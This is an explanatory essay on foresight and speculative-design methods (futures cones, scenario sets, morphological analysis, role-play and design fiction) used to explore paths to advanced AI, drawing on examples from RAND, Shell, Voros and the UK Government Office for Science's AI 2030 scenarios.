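# Futures Cones, Scenarios and Speculative Prototypes as Ways to Explore Paths to Advanced AI

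## What are these methods, and why are they used for advanced AI?

Futures cones, scenarios and speculative prototypes are methods for thinking about the future. They come from two professions, foresight and design. Foresight practitioners, who advise companies, armies and governments on long-range plans, draw diagrams of possible futures, write scenarios and run role-playing games. Designers make objects, films and stories from imagined futures and watch how people react. Both groups now apply their methods to advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work.

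The central term is the scenario, a structured description of one way the future could unfold from present conditions. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) counted 23 variations of technique for making scenarios, in eight categories. Asking what happens if AI systems take over most AI research can show how the main methods differ.

### One question, six methods

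A futures cone is a diagram that widens from the present and sorts futures into classes such as possible, plausible, probable and preferable. A group studying paths to advanced AI would put today's laboratories at the narrow end and alternative outcomes towards the wide end. Research might run many times faster, speed up and then stall for lack of chips, or continue under a law that requires human approval of every large training run. The group would come away with a picture of the range and an argument about which class each outcome belongs in, but would learn little about how the world would get to any of them.

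A scenario set describes several possible futures. Practitioners often start from critical uncertainties, which are factors that are very important to the outcome and very hard to predict. Suppose a group picks two such factors, whether slow experiments hold automated research back and whether one company leads or several keep level. Two answers to each give four combinations, and the group writes a few pages on each. A regulator can then test a proposed licensing rule against all four scenarios to see where it fails. More factors produce many more combinations (four factors with three values each give 81). In morphological analysis, practitioners list all the combinations and then remove the inconsistent ones. They may also name signposts, observable events that would suggest one scenario is becoming more likely than another.

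A single story trades breadth for detail by following one path, perhaps month by month. For example, a laboratory might hand over its coding to AI systems, then its experiments, then the choice of what to try next, with officials finding out late. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, is a well-known story of this kind. Because each step has to lead to the next, readers can point to the step they do not believe.

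A tabletop exercise is a facilitated game in which players act out a scenario as decision-makers, with no scripted ending. For example, one player runs a laboratory, another is a minister, and a third heads a rival firm. The facilitator announces that staff can now check only a small share of the results that AI systems produce, and the players have to decide what to do. The organisers record the decisions, some of which will have surprised the players themselves.

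Designers work at a smaller scale, that of one person's day. A user journey is a step-by-step account of what one person does, knows and feels while dealing with a system. For example, a safety researcher might arrive on Monday to find reports of 400 experiments that AI systems ran over the weekend, with time to read only ten. She reads the ten that another AI system gave the highest risk scores and signs off on the rest. Writing out this journey shows that she approves 390 experiments without independent evidence about them, which a futures cone or a set of scenarios would probably miss. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture*, Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues (2026) used storyboards, a similar method. They asked 20 people with experience in architecture or design to draw how others would deal with robotic walls that change shape. The workshops revealed a conflict between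 automation that acts without being asked and people's wish to stay in control.

The designer might then make the form that the safety researcher signs. Speculative design is the practice of designing objects and situations from imagined futures to provoke thought and debate, not to sell a product. Design fiction is speculative design that places an imagined technology inside a story or an everyday artefact. A diegetic prototype is an imagined product that works inside a story, so that an audience can examine its use and consequences; "diegesis" is the film scholar's word for the fictional world. An example would be an approval form with 390 boxes already ticked, shown in a short film about the researcher's Monday. Narrative prototyping tests an idea about a future technology through a short written or staged story in which people use it. Burdick's *Designing Futures From the Inside* describes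 a similar real case, *Trina*, a story about humanities research tools in the near future, meant to question where developers are taking today's tools.

### What counts as advanced AI

All six answers depend on what "take over most AI research" means. People may still choose every project if AI only writes most of the code, but the safety researcher's problem on Monday morning is far worse if AI also chooses the projects. The broader terms are ambiguous too. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

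*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares AI to an artificial heart, which performs some functions of an organ but differs from it in form and material. On this view, people should judge AI by what it does. A system moves along a spectrum from narrow to general intelligence as its tasks become vaguer and richer and their setting wider. The spectrum has no marked point at which AI becomes "advanced", so each scenario writer has to pick one, and two writers who agree about every technical fact can put the arrival of AGI years apart. Avin adds that people have been poor judges of which tasks will be hard for machines. A system may do a mathematician's work before it can do an office manager's, so a scenario in which AGI arrives on a single date leaves out the period in between, when people would make many of the decisions.

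### Three kinds of scenario, and the probability forecast

Scenarios also differ in the question they answer. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) starts from what the user needs to know and divides scenarios into three kinds, each with two types.

Predictive scenarios describe what will happen. They include forecasts, which follow the most likely course, and what-if scenarios, which vary one condition. A predictive study of automated AI research might extend present trends in chips and spending, then repeat the exercise with a ban on chip exports. Exploratory scenarios describe what could happen. Some deal only with developments outside the user's control, while others include the user's own possible moves, such as a licensing rule if the user is a regulator. Normative scenarios describe how a chosen goal could be reached, either by adjusting present arrangements or by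 transforming them. Backcasting is used to plan a transformation. The group starts from a chosen future, such as one in which people still understand and approve every major advance in AI, and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it.

Börjeson and colleagues include "predictive" scenarios because many practitioners call predictions scenarios, but they concede that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn would have refused to do so.

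In a probability forecast, the forecaster names an event that others can check and states how likely it is, such as a 70% chance that a leading laboratory will let AI systems choose most of its experiments before 2030. Forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. An exploratory set of four scenarios has no such score, because its writers do not mean that each has a 25% chance or that the four together cover everything that could happen. A normative scenario may be quite unlikely and still be useful to people who want to bring it about.

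### From RAND to Shell

Scenario planning began as military work. Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation in California, told brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. *The man who saw the future*, by Art Kleiner in strategy+business, dates the first of these to the late 1940s, while WikiEducator's *A brief history* puts Kahn's foresight work in the 1950s. Leo Rosten, a film-world acquaintance of Kahn's, suggested the name "scenarios". Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel developed a similar practice in France. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), the Americans came to assign likelihoods to outcomes, while the French came to ask what should happen. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell knew both traditions but followed neither, aiming above all for plausible scenarios.

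Shell turned to scenarios because its planning system was failing. In 1965 it had introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven system that covered only six years, too short a time for large oil projects. In *Scenarios* (1985), Pierre Wack, who led much of the later scenario work, recalled the first experiments. Planners at Shell's French company combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, into four scenarios, but these led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. Shell's top managers then received four broader scenarios, each internally consistent, but could not use them.

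Wack's team learned that combining obvious uncertainties is only a start, a lesson that also applies to AI work. Planners also have to find the "predetermined elements", events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which will affect towns downstream within days. Chip factories already under construction might be a comparable element in an AI scenario. The team then studied the interests of each oil-producing country. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for five years and then shrink, which would lead its government to prefer higher prices to higher output. Kleiner writes that during 1972 and early 1973 the planners warned that oil could rise from $2 a barrel to as much as $10. The oil crisis began in October 1973, and by 1975 the price had reached $13.

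Accounts differ on what Shell did with the warning. Wack wrote that management was ready for the crisis, if not for its timing. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) write in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that the company ignored its first scenarios because a small group in London had produced them without involving enough senior leaders. Kleiner takes a middle position in *strategy+business*, writing that some managers resisted, and that the organisation cut waste but often disregarded later warnings. Much of the success story comes from people who worked at Shell. Wilkinson and Kupers also count six scenarios that the planners issued in January 1973 alone, so one that came close to events is weaker evidence of foresight than the legend suggests. The method spread anyway, and 65% of companies in a survey by the consultancy Bain expected to use scenario planning in 2011.

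### From critical design to design fiction

The design tradition is younger and began as a disagreement about the role of designers. DesignCurial's review of *Speculative Everything* credits Anthony Dunne's 1999 book *Hertzian Tales* with changing what it could mean to be a designer. In *Speculative Everything*, Dunne and Raby (2013) pose "what if" questions to open a debate about the futures people want and do not want, rather than to spot trends.

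Julian Bleecker reached a similar idea from computing. Bleecker's reply to a colleague's draft paper on science fiction and the design of everyday computers grew into Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009), whose introduction describes the practice as "making things that tell stories". The writer Bruce Sterling later defined it in Slate (2012) as "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change", a definition that many designers repeat.

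David Kirby originally coined Sterling's key term to explain how scientists use films to win support for technologies. *The Future Is Now* (Kirby, 2010) begins with *Threshold*, a 1981 film in which a surgeon gives a young woman a permanent artificial heart. Robert Jarvik, who invented the real device, designed the one in the film. The story shows that donor hearts are scarce, that the patient remains the same person, and that the machine works. The first real operation of this kind on a living patient followed in December 1982. Kirby calls such scenes "pre-product placements" and notes that their makers leave out anything that would make the technology look risky.

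A diegetic prototype can therefore promote a technology or question it. A company film in which AI systems run a laboratory without mishap would be a diegetic prototype in Kirby's original sense, while the form with 390 ticked boxes is one in Dunne and Raby's sense. Viewers of either need to ask who made it and what the maker left out.

### A map of the tools

Avin's survey sets these methods among the other ways people explore AI futures. It covers nine tools.

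| Tool | What it offers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Novels, films and other fiction | Free imagination, fairly open to new authors | Pull towards extremes; little accountability; a few popular works dominate |
| Studies from one discipline | Depth of fact and argument | Poor predictions; expert disagreement can paralyse readers |
| Surveys | A snapshot of current beliefs | Poor predictions; frequent misunderstandings |
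| Interdisciplinary studies | A broad view and contact with policy-makers | Groupthink; difficulty in setting the scope |
| Evidence synthesis | A broad picture from existing research | Slow work on evidence that changes fast |
| Extrapolation of data trends | Measurements that few people dispute | Feedback and sudden jumps break trends |
| Participatory workshops | Experts and the public explore together | High cost; busy people decline to come |
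| Video games and other interactive fiction | Players can try alternatives | The faults of fiction, plus small budgets |
| Role-play | People with a stake explore a future jointly | Results depend on the facilitator and the expertise present |

On this map, single stories belong with fiction, scenario sets with workshops, and tabletop exercises with role-play. User journeys and prototypes have no row of their own. Avin warns that films favour AI with a body because a robot is easier to show than an algorithm or a network. A designer who builds a physical prototype is under the same pressure to give AI a body.

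Avin concludes that no tool beats all the others, and that realistic, data-based role-play gets too little attention. The chapter's sources date mostly from 2018 or earlier, and parts of it are out of date. For example, Avin knew of no participatory exercise on the long-term future of AI when writing it, but the survey later led to one, a role-playing game called *Intelligence Rising*.

### Why use them for AI, and why not forecast instead?

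One of the three main reasons practitioners give for using these methods is that advanced AI has no close precedent. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, and Wack complained that such forecasts fail when people need them most, at a major change. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent economic forecasters was that US output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%. If AI systems take over AI research, the change could be much larger than a recession, and there is no earlier case from which to estimate its size.

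Avin lists non-linear trends, feedback and possible discontinuities among the reasons extrapolation is difficult. Automated AI research is a feedback loop, since better AI would produce better AI, and it would also change what investors, governments and rival laboratories do. A scenario writer can follow several of these effects at once, while a trend line follows one quantity. Avin also worries that public attention swings between utopia and catastrophe, and wants more work on the outcomes between them.

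The last reason is that laboratories commit money to data centres, and legislators write rules, before anyone has data on how advanced AI behaves. Shell had the same problem with oil projects. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) point out in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* that most large investments are irreversible. They recommend using scenarios to find choices that keep options open and to judge when to take up those options.

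Advocates of quantified forecasting believe that probabilities can usefully be put on the future of AI. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a scale that runs from near certainty through risk, where probabilities are available, to uncertainty, where people can assess outcomes but not their probabilities, and then to ambiguity and chaos. Much of the dispute is about where AI sits on this scale. A forecaster would say that people can always state a probability, even a rough one, and improve it by breaking the question into parts, pooling many judgements and revising as evidence comes in. Scenario planners do something similar without admitting it. They judge likelihood when they call one future plausible and drop another, and a minister who spends more on preparing for one scenario than for another has in effect weighted the two. Stated numbers let others check these judgements and score them against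 what happens, which they can't do if a planner says only that something could happen.

Wack granted part of this, writing that forecasts are reasonably accurate more often than not. Cornelius and colleagues admit that Shell's scenario team underestimated China's rise, the backlash against globalisation and the new scale of terrorism, but they doubt that traditional forecasting would have done better. This is their opinion, and they don't support it with forecast accuracy scores.

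## What does a futures cone show, and what does it leave out?

A futures cone combines four classes of futures, which the Canadian futurist Norman Henchey set out in 1978, with a diagram that came from the US Army. The classes are possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures.

### From an army study to a standard diagram

In November 1986 the US Army's Chief of Staff ordered a study of where the Army should station its forces up to 2020. Two officers, Colonel Stephen Rutz and Lieutenant Colonel Robert McEldowney, thought of a "cone of plausibility" for the study's scenarios, and Charles Taylor, a futurist at the Army War College, worked the idea out. Taylor (1988) named and drew the cone in *Alternative World Scenarios for Strategic Planning*, dated 20 January 1988. Some later writers mistakenly give later dates. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, cites a report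 of October 1990, and Chambers, in *Around the future in eighty worlds*, treats a version from 1993 as the original. The confusion probably arose because Taylor kept reissuing the work. Taylor (1993) describes *Alternative World Scenarios for a New Order of Nations* as a revision of editions from 1988 and 1990.

Taylor's cone stands on its tip, with today at the bottom and 2005 and 2020 as flat planes higher up. Four scenarios rise through it. A scenario belongs inside if each step follows logically from the one before, whether the planner reads it forwards from the present or backwards from 2020. Taylor drew "wild cards" outside the cone. These were disruptive events that planners could not foresee from trends: a major war, a major natural disaster, a worldwide depression, and the Soviet Union becoming a democracy.

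Two of the four scenarios inside the cone still described a Soviet threat in 2020. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, less than four years after the report appeared. Taylor later pointed out that the scenarios had allowed for the decline of the superpowers and for Eastern Europe's turn towards democracy. This is a fair defence, but the rule against disruptive events had kept the largest change out of the plans. Taylor also assumed in 1988 that no scientific or technological breakthrough would give one nation the power to intimidate all others. An AI policy planner who copied this assumption today would leave out some of the futures that worry people most.

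In a 1994 article on the future of health, Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold turned the cone on its side and put Henchey's classes of futures inside it. Hancock still credits Henchey with the classes in *Future thinking can pay off*. Joseph Voros began using an early version in 2000 as a foresight analyst at Swinburne University in Australia, and added more classes over the years. Gall, Vallet and Yannou found in *How to visualise futures studies concepts* (2022) that most of the simplified cones in reports and presentations build on one of these designs.

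### Voros's classes as nested sets

Voros now uses seven classes:

- **Potential** futures are everything beyond the present moment, including futures that nobody can imagine.
- **Preposterous** futures are those that people judge ridiculous or impossible.
- **Possible** futures might happen, but only with knowledge that nobody has yet. Voros's example is warp drive.
- **Plausible** futures could happen, given how people currently understand physical laws and social processes.
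- **Probable** futures are likely to happen, usually because present trends point that way.
- The **projected** future is the single one that results if the past simply continues.
- **Preferable** futures are those that people think ought to happen.

Voros also tried an eighth class, the "predicted" future that someone claims will happen, but dropped it because it discouraged people from considering alternatives.

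Apart from the preferable futures, the classes fit inside one another:

projected ⊂ probable ⊂ plausible ⊂ possible ⊂ imaginable ⊂ potential

The symbol ⊂ means "is contained in", so every probable future is also plausible, but not the reverse. Voros lists preposterous futures as one of the nested sets. They are easier to understand as a ring of futures that people can imagine but do not accept as possible. Voros calls the inner edge of this ring the Clarke–Dator boundary, after the writer Arthur C. Clarke and the futurist James Dator, who held that any useful idea about the future should appear ridiculous.

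Each set of futures needs a date and a stated body of knowledge, because all the classes are judgements that people make in the present. The same idea can move between classes as those judgements change. Voros's standard example is the Moon landing of 1969, which moved from preposterous through most of the other classes and then into the past. Two groups can also classify the same outcome differently on the same day. An AI laboratory that has tested an unreleased model may consider an outcome probable, while outsiders with less evidence consider it only possible.

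A "preferable" future can fall in any of the other classes, because "preferable" depends on values, while the other classes depend on beliefs about what will or can happen. A person may want the projected future to happen, or may want one that everyone else finds preposterous, so backcasting can start anywhere in the cone. People also disagree about which futures are preferable. Chambers notes that civil rights activists in the 1960s objected to spending millions on the Moon landing while many Americans could not afford food or housing. The landing never became preferable to them, even as it became more probable.

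### Where does a proof of the Riemann hypothesis go?

The table places the statement "an AI system proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2030" in cones drawn at four dates. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. It became the most famous open problem in mathematics. The placements before November 2026 are reconstructions, and hindsight makes them look easier than they would have been.

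| Date of the cone | What a group could know | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nobody knows how to build an AI system that can do original mathematics at this level | Possible; preposterous to many people |
| July 2025 | The best model solves about 5% of a new set of very hard problems | Plausible to people who expect current methods to keep improving; only possible to others |
| September 2026 | The best model solves 97.6% of a revised version of the set | Probable to many people |
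| Late November 2026 | A proof exists and has passed independent checks | None; the event is in the past |

In 2022 a careful group would have had no grounds for calling the statement impossible. Its coming true would have required knowledge that nobody had yet, so it fit Voros's definition of "possible". Nobody could be sure that the hypothesis was true. If it had been false, no proof could ever have existed, but the statement would still have counted as a possible future in 2022, because the classes depend on what people know at the time rather than on what can actually happen.

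The percentages come from Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The technology outlet QbitAI reported the later score in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). A model that solves 5% of the benchmark does not have a 5% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis. Benchmark problems have known answers, while an open problem may have none within reach. The two scores, only 14 months apart, do show how fast the evidence behind a class can change. In 1993 Taylor advised planners to update their scenarios at least every five years. A group that waited that long after July 2025 would next review its cone in mid-2030.

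By the autumn of 2026 there was more direct evidence too. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced having found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

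Even now, whether the proof settles a statement depends on the statement's wording. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The November proof therefore does not settle a statement that specifies "an AI system working alone." The proof also came with no paper to explain it, so "mathematicians understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2030" still has a place in the cone. A group in 2022 might not have thought to separate these three statements, and drawing a cone would not have prompted it to.

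### A display without a scale

The cone displays futures that people have already thought of. Gall and colleagues describe it as an aid for explaining concepts, placing ideas during a workshop, or debating theory, and warn readers not to mistake it for a method of making scenarios. They also imagine interactive on-screen versions.

Some practitioners use the cone to prompt ideas. Voros presents the classes of futures from the inside out, so that a group starts with what trends suggest for the next 12 months and ends with "impossible" things that might happen anyway. Taylor (1990), in *Creating Strategic Visions*, describes a course in which each officer picked a trend, researched it for several weeks and traced its consequences 15 years ahead. In both cases, the questions and the research produce the futures, and the cone is a way to organize them.

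A futures cone's width has no unit, and its users disagree about what the width represents. Taylor wrote in 1993 that the cone broadens because people know less about later years. For Gall and colleagues, it broadens because more futures become possible as time passes. These are different, since new evidence can reduce people's ignorance about 2030 without changing how many things could happen by then. So readers cannot compare a cone for AI with a cone for oil prices and conclude that the wider one is more uncertain. The "cone of uncertainty" in project management looks similar, but it narrows as a project nears completion, and its width can represent something measurable, such as the likely error in a cost estimate.

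A statistical fan chart also widens with time, so it is easy to confuse with a futures cone. Central banks use fan charts for inflation, and each band has a stated probability of containing the outcome. Suppose a forecaster in July 2025 had given an 80% chance that the best Tier 4 score in September 2026 would be between 15% and 70%. The real score fell outside that band. One miss proves little, but if only 50 of a hundred such forecasts contained the outcome, instead of about 80, the forecaster would be overconfident. The edges of a futures cone can't be tested this way, because calling a range "plausible" doesn't specify how often outcomes should fall outside it.

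### Who decides what is probable?

Someone has to judge which class each future in the cone belongs to, such as probable or possible. Christophilopoulos (2021), in *Special Relativity Theory Expands the Futures Cone's Conceptualisation of the Futures*, asks who is standing at the tip of the cone, and whether the futures in it belong to the whole world or only to that observer. An AI laboratory, for example, might class the automation of most office work as probable and a slower, union-negotiated version as merely possible, while a trade union could reverse the two. If only the laboratory's cone reaches a ministry, officials will see one party's expectations presented as a general picture of the future. Merzbacher and Carpenter-Urquhart, in *Re-dimensionalizing the Futures Cone*, report a standing criticism that the cone favours dominant views of what "probable" means.

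John Verdon, a reader who replied to Voros's essay, went further and objected to the "probable" class itself. Verdon argued that people can determine a probability only when they know the range of outcomes in advance, as with a die, and that consultants who offer one anyway are making up numbers. This goes too far, since the Brier score also works for forecasts of one-off events. The objection is stronger against the cone than against forecasting, because "probable" on a cone usually comes with no number to score.

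Hejazi (2025), in *Addressing the Limitations of the Futures Cone*, adds that neat categories can persuade a group that it has covered everything, and that such a group will tend to prepare for the probable and neglect radical disruption. Hejazi also objects that the cone treats futures as things that happen to people and leaves out the decisions that bring them about. This objection fits the Riemann example well, since the proof depended on a mathematician's choice of problem as well as on the model's abilities, and the diagram doesn't separate the two. Hejazi's appeals to quantum physics and the nature of time are less convincing, because a planning diagram can be useful or misleading whatever physicists decide about spacetime.

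Chambers objects that the cone shows a single present and no past. People in different positions do not share one "now", and the futures they find believable depend on the histories they know. Taylor had partly anticipated this objection by 1990, when one version of the diagram gained a second cone, opening backwards, so that planners could trace a trend to its origin, but that version still showed a single present for everyone.

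### Fourteen versions and a proposed revision

Gall and colleagues collected 14 published cones, six from scientific literature, six from reports and books, and two from online sources, and do not claim that the sample is complete or representative. All 14 show time running in one direction and a widening range of futures, and most distinguish levels of probability. They have little else in common. Some include wild cards, several have winding paths, and a few include the past. Even the position of preferable futures varies. Voros stretches them across the whole cone, but Dunne and Raby, whose *Speculative Everything* brought the diagram to many designers, put them where the probable meets the plausible. A designer who learned the cone from their book could conclude that people should want only moderately likely futures.

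The revised cone keeps the widening shape and the familiar classes, and makes several changes:

- The label "preferable" becomes "preferred by Group X due to Reasons Y+Z".
- The outer edge is porous, so a path can leave the cone and end in a "black swan", an unlikely outcome with a very large effect.
- Several winding paths lead from the present, and more than one can reach the same outcome.
- Wild cards appear as events at sharp forks in a path.
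- An isolated mark with no path leading to it represents "unknown unknowns", which nobody can anticipate.
- The past is a single path instead of a second cone, because uncertainty about the past concerns evidence and interpretation, not what could still happen.
- The sides curve outwards, since every point on every path opens a new cone of its own.

The new label for preferable futures is the most useful of these, because it makes the user name whose preference the diagram shows. Similar wording would improve the other classes, for example "probable according to Group X, on this date, given this evidence". The curved sides are less useful because, without a unit for the width, a reader cannot tell exponential growth from a cone that was simply drawn wider. Gall and colleagues report success with their cone in teaching, but they do not compare it with a simpler one, and they accept that it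 is complex enough for users to want to simplify it.

### More dimensions, or another shape

A futures cone drawn on paper can show only time and one other dimension, so a future in which AI is powerful and cheap may appear next to one in which it is powerful and tightly rationed. Merzbacher and Carpenter-Urquhart propose treating futures as points in a space with many dimensions, where different worldviews produce different but overlapping projections. They cite Simon Thomas's Hypercone as an existing design of this kind.

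They also use the "curse of dimensionality", an idea from mathematics, to explain why workshops neglect so much of what could happen. Suppose a group describes each future by several factors, each scaled from 0 to 1. Futures in the middle half of the range on one factor fill half the space. Futures in the middle half on all of three factors fill 0.5³, or 12.5%, and on all of ten factors 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A group that uses many factors and considers only futures near the middle on every one therefore misses almost all of the space. But a region's volume is not its probability. Factors such as computing power and model ability tend to rise together, so much of the unexplored space may contain combinations that could hardly occur. The calculation is a reason to consider futures further from the middle, but it doesn't show which ones.

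Other proposals abandon the cone's logic altogether. Christophilopoulos replaces it with the light cone of physics, which contains every event that a present event could affect and has no internal classes. Nobody then has to judge what is plausible, but almost any future that an AI planner might care about would fall inside the light cone, so it could not help the planner choose between them. Hejazi's Adaptive Futures Mesh is a network with feedback loops and "dark matter nodes" for unknown unknowns, and it has not been tested empirically. Chambers describes the Entangled Time Tree of Terry and colleagues, a baobab whose roots are many pasts, some forgotten or erased, and whose branches are several presents. The tree includes histories that the cone omits, but it is harder to grasp than the cone, whose main attraction is that a newcomer can understand it in a minute.

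### The case for keeping it

Defenders can accept much of this criticism because they expect less of the cone than its critics do. *The Futures Cone*, an essay in the newsletter Foresight Present, starts from the "official future", the beliefs about the outside world that an organisation implicitly expects to come true, and uses the cone to show that there are always many alternatives to it. In their review of scenario methods, Bishop and colleagues likewise treat preparing for several plausible futures, not just the expected one, as a central principle of the field. Taylor made the same case in 1988, arguing that planning against a single scenario drawn from current trends could work reasonably well for up to two years but became steadily harder to justify over ten or twenty.

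If a group describes twenty detailed futures, the most likely may have only a 10% chance of happening. If the group plans only for that one, there is a 90% chance that a different future will occur. As Herman Kahn put it, "the most likely future isn't". A mathematics department that planned its hiring in July 2025 on the assumption that AI would remain an assistant with routine calculations was planning for a single future in this way. Even a rough cone on a whiteboard, with no units and debatable labels, could have prompted someone to ask what the department would do if AI began to settle famous open problems before the new staff had finished their first contracts.

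It is less certain whether cones have this effect. Taylor taught the method to future military leaders and admitted that none of the course's objectives gave a firm basis for judging whether it had worked. The defence also depends on which cone a group uses. In Taylor's original, the edge marks the limit of the plausible, and planners could leave anything beyond it out of their scenarios. Voros's version includes preposterous futures, so a group has to write down the outcomes it refuses to believe in, and others can at least ask why it rejects them.

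## How are sets of contrasting AI scenarios built?

A futures cone displays futures that people already have in mind. To build a set of contrasting scenarios, practitioners start with the factors that could change how the future turns out, combine the possible values of those factors, and write up a few of the combinations.

### Two uncertainties, four worlds

The simplest version is the two-axis method, in which a group turns two critical uncertainties into axes with contrasting ends. Crossing the axes gives four quarters. The group names each one and writes an account of how the world came to be that way.

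The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* builds four scenarios for 2030 by crossing the pace of AI advancement with workers' readiness to use it. Rapid advances and a ready workforce produce "Supercharged Progress", in which productivity soars. The other three scenarios combine rapid advances with unready workers, slow advances with ready workers, and slow advances with unready workers. A company planning a training programme can ask what the programme would be worth in each scenario.

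Four worlds are easy to remember, and neighbouring worlds differ in only one factor, so readers can trace a difference in outcome to its cause. The method works only if the two factors can vary independently. If rapid advances always left workers unready, for example, the world with rapid advances and ready workers could not happen.

Two axes are often too few for AI. The Forum's grid has no axis for who controls the systems, whether they are safe, or whether the United States and China are in conflict. A writer can add these factors to the narratives, but readers then can't tell whether a boom in one world comes from its skilled workers or from a peaceful decade. Making each factor an axis would avoid this, but each extra yes/no factor doubles the number of worlds. Three factors give eight worlds and nine give 512, which is too many to write or read.

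### Morphological analysis, step by step

Morphological analysis is a way to use many factors and still end up with a few scenarios. It usually goes as follows:

1. The group chooses the factors and defines each one precisely enough for different people to agree on whether it has happened.
2. It gives each factor a few values, such as yes and no, or low, medium and high.
3. It lists every combination of values.
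4. It compares values two at a time and deletes every combination that contains an incompatible pair.
5. It selects from the remaining combinations, or groups similar ones together.
6. It writes a narrative for each, adding the detail that the values leave out.

Suppose a group uses three yes/no factors, which give eight combinations: AI systems do most AI research, one company is far ahead of its rivals, and a treaty limits large training runs. If the group decides that a treaty would stop AI systems from taking over research, that single judgement removes the two combinations in which there is a treaty and AI systems do most AI research, a quarter of the set.

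Checking pairs also saves work when there are many factors. Nine yes/no factors have 512 whole combinations but only 144 pairs of values to check. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a much larger case, which is not about AI. Its eleven factors have 45 values between them, giving 4.05 million possible worlds in 2040 but fewer than a thousand pairs of values. The researchers judged how the values would influence one another, and software added up these influences to find the few combinations stable enough to last. The software did not check the judgements, so a wrong one about a single pair could still remove many worlds that might happen.

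### The UK government's five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, built its first set of AI scenarios for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how a long list of questions became five scenarios.

The team began with 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It then described two extreme outcomes for each in 2030. The Office admits that these pairs were "unrealistically binary", but they gave a countable set of 32 (2⁵) combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent, which left 13.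 Experts then voted for the five that would make a diverse and interesting set. The team restored the detail only after the vote, by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor.

The elimination step removed 19 combinations that were internally inconsistent. The vote then removed eight consistent ones, so a future's absence from the final five does not show that the experts thought it unlikely. The Office also deliberately left out largely benign scenarios, and none of the five scored above 3 for global cooperation. An official using the set to test a policy that relied on close cooperation would not have seen how the policy performed in favourable conditions.

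The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced this set in June 2026 because AI, investment and geopolitics had changed so much. The Office kept broadly the same uncertainties but separated job losses from adoption, making six. It rewrote all the narratives and tested them in expert workshops and peer review, but it does not describe a new round of elimination and voting. Four of the five scenarios have a close predecessor in the older set. The Office added the other, Augmented Growth, to better balance risks and opportunities.

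| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores run from 1, the lowest outcome the Office considers plausible for 2030, to 5, the highest. Even a 1 for capability means AI well beyond the systems of 2026, and a 5 means AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A high score for security means safer AI, and a high score for displacement means AI mostly replaces workers.

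The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, and in both, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs people can do remotely, and unemployment rises to recession levels. The pair is a useful warning against predicting social outcomes from AI's abilities alone. But the two scenarios differ on all five other factors, so an official can't use them to work out which factor matters most and would do better with a two-axis grid.

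The table also has no world in which AI is highly capable and few people use it. The Office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it accepts that law, culture or limited access could prevent this.

None of the scenarios includes intervention by the UK government, although other governments act in all of them. The Office wanted officials to be able to add a policy and see what changed. In the 2023 exercise, it conceded that a government doing nothing until 2030 was implausible, so each scenario describes conditions for testing policies rather than a future the Office expects. The Office gives no likelihoods for the 2026 scenarios, which it says are outside its scope.

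### From 512 combinations to five stories

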